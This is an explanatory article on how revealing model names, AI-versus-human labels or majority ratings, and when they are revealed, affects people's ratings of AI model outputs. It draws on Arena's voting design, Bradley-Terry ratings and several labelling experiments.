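# Blinding and the timing of information when people rate AI model outputs

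## What can raters be shown, and when?

Companies that build AI language models, and researchers who study them, ask people to rate the models' responses. These raters may be paid annotators, experts or volunteer users, and they either score responses or choose between them. Blinding means that raters judge a response without being told which model, or what kind of author, produced it. Raters can also learn how other people judged the same response. Such information can change the score a rater gives, or how sure the rater feels about it, and the effect may depend on when the rater learns it.

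### Why people rate responses, and in what form

Many requests to a language model have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test but will struggle to judge a cover letter or travel advice, so developers ask people which response they prefer. They use the results to rank models against each other and to train them. For training, developers use many of these choices to teach a second system, called a reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model, which can pass on the raters' shared habits to the language model. Raters also check safety, for instance by judging whether a response gives usable help with a crime.

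Ratings come in two main formats. For an absolute score, the rater judges one response on its own, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. For a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose pairwise comparison for their public rating website because it is hard to hold a large and varied crowd to one grading standard. Two people who disagree about what deserves a 5 can still agree on which of two responses is better.

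A pairwise vote does not show whether the winning response was any good, so absolute scores are better suited to safety checks, where both responses may be unacceptable. Chiang and colleagues gave their users a "both are bad" button, but they acknowledge that their study measures helpfulness and overlooks safety.

The rating format also affects which information can distort a result. Suppose raters mark down anything they believe a machine wrote. On an absolute scale, every response they attribute to a machine loses points. If a rater compares two responses and attributes both to machines, both lose points and the choice may well stay the same. Information can change the outcome of a comparison only if it favours one response over the other.

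### Three kinds of information

Model identity is the name, version or maker of the model that wrote a response. A rater who learns it can let what they have heard about that company or product influence their rating.

Whether an AI or a person wrote the text is less specific than which model wrote it, and it matters where human and machine writing compete. Experimenters usually convey both facts through a source label, which is any statement to the rater about who or what wrote the text. The label may be false, which lets an experimenter put two different labels on the same text. If the experimenter also assigns the labels to raters at random, any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the labels.

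A majority rating is the verdict that most earlier raters gave on the same response, or a summary such as their average. It shows the rater how other people answered the question they are about to answer, rather than anything about the author. It may therefore be good evidence, but it is also easy to copy. A model's place on a public leaderboard is slightly different because it summarises a crowd's opinions of the model over many prompts, rather than opinions of the response being rated.

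### Four timings

The reveal is the moment when a rater sees which model wrote a response or what the majority rating was. A study's organiser can omit the reveal, place it before the rater reads the response, or delay it until the rater has recorded a first judgement, which may be a score or a choice. If the reveal comes after the first judgement, the organiser must also decide whether to lock that judgement or let the rater revise it.

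When a rater locks in a judgement of a response before seeing the information, that judgement is as blind as one from a rater who never sees it. But the information can still affect how the rater judges later responses. For example, a rater who has just learned which model writes in cheerful bullet points may recognise that style in the next response.

When raters can revise their scores after seeing the information, the study gets two judgements from each of them. The difference suggests how far the information moved that rater, although people also change their minds on a second look without new information. Raters who see the information before judging give only one judgement, which doesn't show how they would have scored the output without it.

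### One vote on Arena

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena for a time. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

In the site's battle mode, the user writes a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their responses side by side without the models' names. The user votes for one response or, in the version that Chiang and colleagues describe, declares a tie or calls both bad. A user who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair before voting. After the vote, the site shows which models wrote the responses and draws new models for the next vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

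According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings, so a user who changes their mind after seeing the names cannot alter the ranking by voting again. Arena applied the same rule in its launch post, which analysed only votes cast before the names were revealed. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations containing words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI", because a response can reveal which model wrote it.

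Battle mode therefore reveals the models' identities only after the user's first judgement is locked. In Arena's second mode, called side by side, the user picks two models by name and can then vote on their responses. Arena (2026) orders the menu of models by crowd ranking, so users see each model's name and relative position before reading either response. LMArena collected these votes for research but kept them off the leaderboard because the models are not anonymous.

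Comparing votes from the two modes would not isolate the effect of model names. Side-by-side users also choose which models to test and may enter different prompts, and either difference could affect their votes.

Some Arena voters never learn which model they voted for. Companies test unreleased models on the site, and under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each of these models has its own anonymous label. When the names are revealed after the vote, the voter sees only that label and not the model's maker. Arena does not let users change the vote that counts after they see the names.

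Annotators who use NVIDIA's *Arena*, a rating tool separate from this website, also vote blind between the outputs of two anonymised models. The website's votes are used for more than its leaderboard. Its *How It Works* tells users that the company behind the website shares some of their feedback with developers, who use it to improve their models. LMArena has claimed that user preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

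### From votes to ratings

A vote yields a winner and a loser, or a tie. To turn millions of votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that dates from 1952. It gives every competitor one number for its strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one beats the other. Chiang and colleagues write it in this form, where ξ is a model's strength and e is the base of natural logarithms:

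P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Leaderboards usually show the same curve in different units, borrowed from chess. The code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces from Arena's notebook uses powers of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting rating of 1,000. With R for the rating in these units, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Turned round, it gives the rating gap that matches a win rate p:

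R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

If two models each win half of their battles against each other, their ratings are equal. If A beats B in 60% of battles, A's rating is about 70 points higher. If B also beats C in 60%, A should be rated about 141 points above C and beat it in roughly 69% of battles, even if the two have never been compared directly. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

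Arena first rated models with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for people, who improve with practice. Arena later switched to finding the one set of fixed ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site, gives two reasons for the switch. Most models stay the same after release, and the site has the full record of votes. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

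The formula also shows why small biases matter. If two models write equally well, each wins 50% of their battles when names are hidden. If showing the names raised the better-known model's win rate to 55%, its lead would grow from zero to 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. This would happen if only one voter in ten always picked the better-known model and the other nine split evenly, giving it 10% + 45% = 55% of the votes.

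The 55% is an invented figure, and measuring how far names move raters would take an experiment. But a shift of 35 points would be large near the top of the table. On 22 November 2026, Arena rated the first model 1,527 and the fifteenth 1,493, a difference of 34 points. The first and second models were seven points apart, which gives the first an expected win rate of about 51% against the second. The same change in win rate moves the ratings more when models are further apart. For example, a rise from 75% to 80% widens the gap by 50 points.

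### Random error and shared bias

Votes are noisy even when nothing has misled the voters. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a sample of Arena battles blind, using a search engine to check facts and spending several minutes on each. Two of these experts agreed in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for another. Ordinary users agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases. Some prompts have no single right answer, so sensible people differ, and users also made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

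Random errors of this sort largely cancel over many votes, because voters are as likely to misread the response on the left as the one on the right. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes. In a copy of the text leaderboard from 18 November 2026, Arena gave a margin of ±10 points to a model with 4,273 votes, ±5 to one with 20,779 and ±3 to one with 84,375.

Careless voting shrinks the measured gap between two models, and collecting more votes does not correct this. People who click at random give some wins to the weaker model, although the order of the two models stays correct. This may partly explain why GPT-4-Turbo beat the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of users' votes but in 87% and 89% of the two experts' judgements.

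Collecting more votes does not cancel a bias that pushes many raters in the same direction. In the earlier example of the two equal models and the famous name, a bias of five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance after 100 votes, when the margin of error on the win rate is about ±10 points. After 10,000 votes, the margin is about ±1 point. The study would then report a win rate between 54% and 56%, or a lead of roughly 28 to 42 rating points, and the correct answer of 50% would lie well outside that range.

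Arena found shared biases of another kind in 2026. In its direct mode, a user chats with one chosen model and normally casts no vote. From March, the site turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began to count the votes. The extra votes narrowed the margins of error, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records two new biases in them, one favouring the model on the left and the other favouring models from the same organisation as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate its effect and remove it from the ratings.

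The correction is possible because the source of the bias varies separately from the model. A model appears on the left in some battles and on the right in others, and it only sometimes follows a chat with a model from the same company, so the data show how it fares in each case. A model's true name, however, never varies separately from the model. If everyone who voted on a model could see its name, no statistical term could separate the effect of the responses' quality from the effect of the name's reputation. Separating them requires collecting votes with the name hidden or with a different name on the same text.

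## Does knowing which model wrote a response change its rating?

The direct test would be to show raters the same response under one of two model names, assigned at random, and compare the scores. Nobody seems to have published such a test with human raters and real model names. In the closest experiments, researchers change what people hear about a model before they use it, and mostly measure opinions of the model rather than scores for a response. These experiments make it likely that a name can shift a rating, but they don't show by how much.

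### One model, three introductions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant worked with one of six models. The researchers used public rankings to choose a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families: OpenAI's GPT (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and Anthropic's Claude (versions of Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and Claude 4).

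Before starting, each participant saw a landing page for a model from the same family. It gave the model's name, release year, knowledge cutoff date and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of other models in the family. For 54 participants, the page described the model they were actually using (the "matched" group). Another 54 read about a stronger model than theirs ("oversold"), and the remaining 54 read about a weaker one ("undersold"). An oversold participant might chat with GPT-3.5 believing it was GPT-5.

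Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry in each won $10. Before and after the tasks, they filled in two questionnaires about the model. In one, they rated how useful and easy to use it was. In the other, they rated how intelligent it seemed by placing it between opposites such as "incompetent" and "competent".

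The average ratings before use were as follows:

| Introduction | Perceived intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| Matched | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Undersold | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The oversold group rated perceived intelligence 0.67 points higher on average than the undersold group did, a gap of about two-thirds of the standard deviation within the groups (Cohen's d = 0.66). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen undersold one about 68% of the time. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the landing page had no effect (p = 0.0009). The gap in usefulness was smaller (d = 0.43, p = 0.029), and it is weaker evidence because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

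Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the unflattering pages. Undersold participants rated the model 0.54 points lower than the matched group did (p = 0.007), while oversold participants rated it only 0.13 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The paper is inconsistent about when participants answered the first questionnaires. The procedure section places them before the landing page, but the results section attributes the gap between the groups to the page, which is possible only if participants saw it first. Random groups would rarely differ this much by chance, so participants probably did see the page first.

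### Did the gap survive use?

People naturally expect less of a model after reading that it is weak, but their opinions can change once they use it. After the three tasks, participants whose landing page had undersold the model had raised their ratings, and those whose page had oversold it had lowered theirs. Ratings also fell slightly among participants whose page had described the model accurately. The further the landing page was from the truth, the more people revised their opinion.

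Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed without closing, but the text and tables of their paper don't include the groups' average ratings after use or a test of the difference between them. The appendix compares the groups' ratings only before use. For the later ratings, the researchers analyse how much each person's opinion changed.

It is plausible that the introduction still affected opinions after use, but the published tests do not establish it, because those changes are consistent with the gap either closing or persisting. Suppose the undersold group raised its intelligence ratings by 0.40 points and the oversold group lowered its ratings by 0.27. The original gap of 0.67 would be gone. If the changes were 0.20 and 0.10 instead, more than half of the gap would remain. In both cases, the groups revise their ratings in the same directions, and people who were further from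 the truth tend to revise more.

A test of the final ratings would also have to account for the groups using different models. The study could not undersell the weakest model in a family or oversell the strongest. So 36 of the 54 oversold participants used a bottom-tier model and the other 18 used a middle-tier one, while 36 of the undersold participants used a top-tier model. If both groups gave the same final ratings, the effect of the flattering page might have offset the effect of the weaker model. The middle tier offers a cleaner comparison because all three groups used the same two models, but it has only 18 people per group.

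### Output quality and disappointment

The quality of the finished work depended on the real model. GPT-5 marked each entry from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Its instructions left out which model had helped and what the participant had read. Each step up in the model's true tier raised the overall mark by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in how the model was introduced, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.276).

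The introduction may still have had a moderate effect on the work, since the p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.11 to 0.38 standard deviations per step. The marks were also noisy. GPT-5's marks had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, about the same as the correlation between one human rater and another. Still, marking without names picked up the real difference between strong and weak models.

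Participants tended to raise their opinion of their model if they said it had exceeded their expectations or if they had become more confident about working with it. The strength of these links was between 0.36 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect relationship. People who produced better work were not detectably more likely to raise their opinion of the model.

The link with expectations is less surprising than it looks, because someone who says that a model beat their expectations has nearly said that their opinion of it went up. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions used different scales and came at different times, but that doesn't make the answers independent. Annoyance during the work may also affect a person's opinion without showing in the final entry.

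Even so, the result makes it harder to predict whether a name will raise or lower a rating. A rater who expects excellence may read a response generously, or may mark it down for falling short. On the letters task, undersold participants were the most likely to say the model had exceeded their expectations. They averaged 2.37 on a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded), against 2.06 for the oversold group and 1.98 for the matched group. A prestigious name could therefore lower a model's ratings among people who feel let down.

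### Why this was not a test of names on responses

Each participant in this experiment judged responses from their own conversations, and the introduction seems to have changed how they wrote to the model. On the letters task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, often asking for another attempt, while undersold participants sent fewer and longer ones that built on the model's ideas. The oversold group's entries were also about twice as close to the model's wording. If two people rated the same model differently at the end, the reason may be that one of them got better responses from it.

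A fixed response would remove that problem and let raters score the response itself, whereas these questionnaires asked about the model as a whole. The landing page also combined a name with capability scores, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name.

Every participant also saw the page before using the model. None of them judged an unnamed model first and then learned its identity, so the study cannot show whether a later reveal would have changed their ratings less.

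Morabito and colleagues nevertheless extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. Arena's official rankings count only votes cast before the names appear, so the conclusion applies better to customer surveys, ratings inside a named product and Arena's side-by-side votes. The researchers recommend that any evaluation relying on users' judgements either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations and adjust for them.

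### Other cues, and one that made little difference

Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, used a task closer to ordinary rating. In two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, they raised or lowered expectations with short introductory statements and then measured judgements of suggestions. Higher expectations led to better scores for suggestions of equal quality, among both people and language models. The distortion grew as expectations moved further from actual performance. The abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and it refers to expectation cues in general rather than the names of competing models.

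Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, introduced the same chatbot to different people as caring, manipulative or without motives. Those who came to see it as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. However, this comparison groups people by what they ended up believing rather than what they were told, so a pleasant conversation could have produced both the belief and the high ratings.

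In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, supposedly from an American company, or ZhengheAI, supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's starting opinion on government surveillance or social media. Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions and integrity less, but trusted the competence of both chatbots about equally. Yet after three rounds, both had changed people's opinions by similar amounts. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter, largely supported the absence of an effect.

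The study measured persuasion rather than ratings, and the invented names it used had no track record. But it is a reason not to assume that every difference in people's first impressions of models will carry over to how they judge the models' writing.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) describes an experiment outside AI in which Huber and colleagues (2022) sent academic referees one manuscript under different authors' names. Referees rated it as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. The effect may be smaller for AI responses, since a product name may impress an annotator less than a famous scientist's name impresses a referee.

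### False names and automated judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models' responses, and researchers have tested how false names affect these judgments when the texts stay the same. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts. Each model then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false ones. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels, 11% with true labels and 51% when the same posts carried Claude's name. Across the study, labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points but the quality scores by no more than 12. A vote records only the winner, so a small bonus for one name can reverse the choice between two nearly equal posts. The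 study covers only ten titles and reports no significance tests, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

Popov found smaller effects in newer models. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four documents he had written, and changed only the file name, for instance to "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 marks on a ten-point scale, most of the average effects were smaller than 0.1 points, and the largest was 0.28. The effects varied a good deal between documents. Compared with rival models' names, Claude's own name lowered the mark Claude gave one document by 0.56 points and raised the mark it gave another by 0.75. Because large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, a study of human raters would need many different responses to find out whether people behave the same way.

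### Is a name bias or evidence?

One can object that raters who take a model's name into account aren't making a mistake, since some models are more accurate than others. It seems odd to forbid raters from using what they know about a model's record.

Suppose that model A answers 90% of factual questions correctly and model B answers 60% correctly. A rater judges each answer as right or wrong, and is correct 70% of the time, both for right answers and for wrong ones. If the rater marks an answer wrong, how likely is it to be right?

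If each model gives 100 answers, A gets 90 right and B gets 60 right. The check wrongly finds an error in 27 of A's right answers and correctly finds one in 7 of its 10 wrong answers, so 27 of the 34 answers with an apparent error (79%) are right. For B, the check finds an error in 18 of the 60 right answers and 28 of the 40 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 46 answers with an apparent error (39%) are right.

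So the same check with the same result should lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the model. Someone deciding whether to rely on this one answer is better off knowing which model wrote it, provided the model's record is accurate and covers similar questions. The name helps most when the rater can't easily check the response. It helps much less with a joke, where the study is meant to measure the rater's own amusement.

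The trouble starts when researchers use these verdicts to find out how good the models are. Compare blind raters, who simply report what their check found, with raters who know each model's record and give whichever verdict is more likely to be correct:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 90% | 60% |
| Answers that blind raters call right | 66% | 54% |
| Answers that informed raters call right | 100% | 54% |

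The informed raters call all of A's answers right, because even an answer with an apparent error is probably right if A wrote it. Their individual verdicts on A are therefore more accurate than the blind raters' (90% against 70%). But their verdicts no longer depend on the answers, so they would have given A the same score without reading any of them.

The blind raters' scores are too close together because their checks are unreliable, but researchers can correct for that. The checks pass 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the share they pass is 30% plus 0.4 times the model's true accuracy. Researchers can use this formula to convert the scores of 66% and 54% back to the true accuracies of 90% and 60%. They can estimate how reliable the raters are by including some answers that they already know to be right or wrong. They cannot recover A's accuracy from a score of 100% that raters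 would have given whatever they found.

Now suppose that A's maker releases a worse version under the same name, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Blind raters would call 54% of its answers right, the same as for B, and the ranking would show a tie. Informed raters who still trusted the old record would call all of A's answers right. Suppose instead that A stays at 90% and B improves to match it. Raters who relied on the old records would call 100% of A's answers right and 66% of B's, so B would seem worse than A even though they were equally accurate.

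Adding more raters makes this worse. Suppose five raters independently check one of A's answers and all find an error. Each correctly concludes from A's record and their own check that the answer is 79% likely to be right, so all five call it right. But if someone had combined the five checks and counted A's record only once, they would have put the chance at about 12%. The unanimous vote hides strong evidence of a mistake because all five raters counted the same record.

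A leaderboard can repeat the error over time. Its ranking contributes to a model's reputation, which later raters may use when they vote if they can see the model's name. The old result is then counted again as new evidence. If the ratings are blind, a reader can combine them with the model's earlier record and count each once. Real raters won't follow the arithmetic so strictly, but any weight they give to the name pushes the ranking towards what people already thought.

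The same problem can affect training. A reward model that learns from raters' choices is usually given the prompt and the responses, but not the names of the models that wrote them. If raters favoured a response because of the name attached to it, the reward model may learn to favour something in the text instead, such as the named model's usual tone or layout. It would then give higher scores to other responses that resemble those of the model with the better reputation.

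## Does being told that an AI wrote a text change its rating?

Researchers have tested this question far more often than the question about model names. They usually find that people prefer a text, or trust it more, when it is labeled as written by a human rather than an AI. The size of the effect varies widely between tasks, and in one experiment it appeared only when the text contained a bad argument.

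### No label, true label, false label

An experimenter can isolate a label's effect by showing the same texts to three groups, one with no labels, one with true labels and one with false labels. Haverals and Martin (2026) used this design in *The Human-Authorship Halo* to study how people judge literary style.

Haverals and Martin took their human texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They used 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. They recruited 580 people through Prolific and analysed the choices of 556, after excluding two who ran out of time and 22 who failed attention checks. Each person saw five pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage that better matched a given style, such as Cockney or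 science fiction.

| Group | People | Label on GPT-4's passage | Label on Queneau's passage | Chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 186 | None | None | 55.3% |
| True labels | 185 | AI | Human | 47.8% |
| False labels | 185 | Human | AI | 61.5% |

Honest disclosure lowered the preference for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 percentage points, measured as the difference between the blind group and the true-label group. This turned a slight preference for GPT-4's passages into a roughly even split. In Arena's rating units, a lead of 37 points would become a deficit of 15.

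That drop may occur because people mark down anything labelled as AI, or because the label helps them notice real weaknesses in machine writing, such as stock phrases. In the false-label group, GPT-4's share rose by 6.2 points from the blind figure of 55.3%, so people seem to have followed the label itself. If the label only helped them find real weaknesses, they would have found few in Queneau's passages, and GPT-4's share would have stayed near the blind figure.

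The true-label and false-label groups differed by 13.7 points (61.5 − 47.8), which is the full effect of swapping the labels and the sum of 7.5 and 6.2. This is a Cohen's h of 0.28, which is small by convention. Swapping moves the human label from one passage to the other, so the difference is about twice the change expected if a website began showing true labels.

Haverals and Martin's margins of about ±3 points on each percentage match what independent choices would give, but each person made five choices, so the margins are probably too narrow. The 13.7-point effect would still exceed somewhat wider margins. The wording of the labels is a more serious limitation. They read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the effect may come from the prestige of a published author. The bias remained when Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment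 with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only AI models acted as judges in those repeats.

### Honest disclosure on everyday questions

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of true labels on more ordinary material. It used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, ranging from "What started WWII?" to a question about a programming tool. Each participant saw up to five questions, each with one human answer and one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1.

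The 445 people who did not know the sources chose the human answer 29% of the time, compared with 33% for the 401 who saw the sources. The difference before rounding is 3.6 points, about half of the 7.5-point difference that accurate labels made in the literary experiment. Despite the paper's title, people who saw the sources still chose the AI answer two-thirds of the time.

The evidence for this shift is also weaker. If all the choices were independent, the 95% range would run from about 0.6 to 6.5 points. In their main analysis, Parshakov and colleagues allowed for similarity between participants of the same gender, which left only three groups (female, male and not stated). Standard errors based on so few groups are unreliable, and the reported result that disclosure shifted men's choices but not women's depends on them. The study also had no group that saw false labels, so the researchers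 could not tell whether people followed the label or used it to find real faults.

### A bonus for humans or a penalty for AI?

When raters choose between a text labelled as human-written and one labelled as AI-written, researchers can't tell whether the human label helped or the AI label hurt. To separate the two effects, they need scores for individual texts and a group of raters who see no label.

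In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label. In reality, people had written all the comments with some help from AI. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter.

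| Label | People | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 103 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 100 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 101 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 103 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 98 | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Fallacious comments labelled as human-written scored 0.95 points higher than unlabelled ones, while the AI label barely changed the score. Without the unlabelled group, the 0.82-point gap between the human and AI labels could have been mistaken for a drop caused by the AI label.

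Labels made no detectable difference to the ratings of sound comments, which averaged about 3.84. The human label reduced the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. The effect of the label depended strongly on whether the comment contained a fallacy (partial η² = 0.44, where 0.14 is conventionally considered large).

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, also compared labelled content with a blind baseline. According to Parshakov and colleagues' summary, people rated content higher when they attributed it to human experts, while knowing that AI was involved barely changed their ratings. Both results suggest favouritism towards people more than hostility to AI.

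It is surprising that unlabelled comments scored so low, since readers might be expected to assume that a person wrote them. Perhaps people now suspect that any unlabelled comment came from an AI. Or perhaps being told that a human wrote a comment reassures readers more than just assuming it. The ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected fit either explanation.

### Where raters look and how sure they feel

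Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, used an eye tracker to record where 40 people looked as they rated health information. Each participant read 12 questions with answers and never saw the same answer twice. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and the researchers put human and AI labels on both kinds.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label, a gap of about a fifth of the standard deviation. The actual source of the text made a larger difference than the label. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62, whatever the label. The paper's text reports p < 0.001 and an effect size of 0.39 for the label effect, but a table reports p = 0.01 and 0.23, so the exact strength of the effect is uncertain. Sun, Ma and colleagues also reported that people trusted AI-written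 text more, but trusted text more when it was labelled as human-written, in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40.

In the eye-tracking data, participants looked more at the label when it named a human and more at the answer when the label named an AI. A human label may partly replace careful reading, and differences in working time fit this interpretation. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the groups whose labels put a human first finished in about 25 minutes, while the others took about 28. Haverals and Martin's blind participants took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict, while those who saw labels took about 90.

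People may study an AI-labelled answer closely because they already distrust it, so gaze and reading time do not prove that the reading caused the ratings. The eye-tracking study also had no unlabelled condition, so it is unclear whether the human label reduced reading or the AI label increased it.

Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each judgement. Confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5, and the labels had no detectable effect on it. People who saw the human label gave bad arguments much higher marks but felt just as sure, so their calibration was worse. Discarding the ratings that people felt unsure about would therefore not remove the label's influence.

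People who saw no label were slightly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones (3.82 against 3.93). The researchers found no such difference in the labelled groups and suggested that labels may inflate confidence. But their test of whether the difference varied between groups was not significant at the 5% level, so the study does not establish this effect.

### When is the effect large?

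Telling people that an AI wrote a text may affect their ratings most when quality is a matter of taste. The best support comes from creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and consistently found lower ratings when people believed that an AI had written or helped to write a piece. The lower ratings were associated with a sense that the writing was less authentic. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the researchers leave open whether this penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

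At the other extreme, Haverals and Martin ran a small test with lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Any reader can check that Wright's translation obeys the rule and that GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. People did not choose GPT-4's version more often when it was labeled as human. Six of 33 people chose it under the false label, compared with 12 of 31 under true labels.

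However, the human label didn't help GPT-4's science-fiction passage either, although science fiction has no rule that a reader could check so easily. The passage's share was 61% under true labels and 55% under false ones. With about 30 people per group, results for single styles are too noisy to settle the question.

Ease of checking probably matters, but the other studies also show that it does not explain the whole pattern. Readers can spot a fallacy without outside knowledge, yet the human label had a very large effect on ratings of fallacious comments. Expert annotators often disagree about these comments, however, so checking them is hard in practice. Most people in the health study had no medical background to help them check the answers, yet the label changed their trust only slightly. In Parshakov and colleagues' regression, the shift even appears smaller for humanities questions,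 which included the purpose of life, than for health questions.

There is little evidence that experts are less influenced by being told who wrote a text. None of these four studies directly compared experts with lay people. Parshakov and colleagues found that people with programming skills moved further towards human answers after disclosure, although the doubts about the study's standard errors apply here too. The academic referees were experts, yet a Nobel laureate's name led them to give a manuscript higher marks.

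A label can also have no effect because raters overlook it or do not believe it. If one rater in five ignores the label, a ten-point effect among the rest will appear as eight points overall. At the end of Nahar and colleagues' experiment, 415 of the 505 participants correctly identified their label, and the effect on fallacious comments held among them, though some may have remembered the label without believing it. Haverals and Martin's results provide some indirect evidence that people did not widely doubt the false labels. If they had, those labels should have moved choices much less than the true ones did, but the shifts were similar (6.2 and 7.5 points).

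The effect of an AI label may also depend on the other texts in a study. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues put AI or human labels on the same human-written Airbnb profiles. The AI label reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. But participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment saw just one label throughout and still showed a large effect, so a visible mixture is not always necessary.

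According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Li and colleagues found that disclosing AI use lowered quality ratings on average and made readers disagree more. Some readers became highly critical of AI-assisted text, while others were unaffected.

Labels also affect AI judges to varying degrees. When Haverals and Martin gave their task to 13 AI models, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, 2.5 times the effect on people. Nahar and colleagues found almost no label effect in three models. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges in Sun, Wu and colleagues' health study, where models gave higher trust scores to content labeled as human. The difference between these two studies' results is therefore more likely due to the task or the prompt than to the choice of model.

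### From "AI or human" to model names

These experiments make it more plausible that model names affect ratings, because they show that a source label influences ratings even when the text stays the same. They do not show which name would raise ratings or by how much.

Part of the AI-versus-human effect should disappear when both responses come from AI models, because any penalty for AI writing applies to both and neither benefits from a human label. The remaining influence is the rater's opinion of each company or product, as in Morabito and colleagues' experiment with flattering and unflattering introductions. This influence could be weaker than that of the human label, or stronger among people with firm loyalties.

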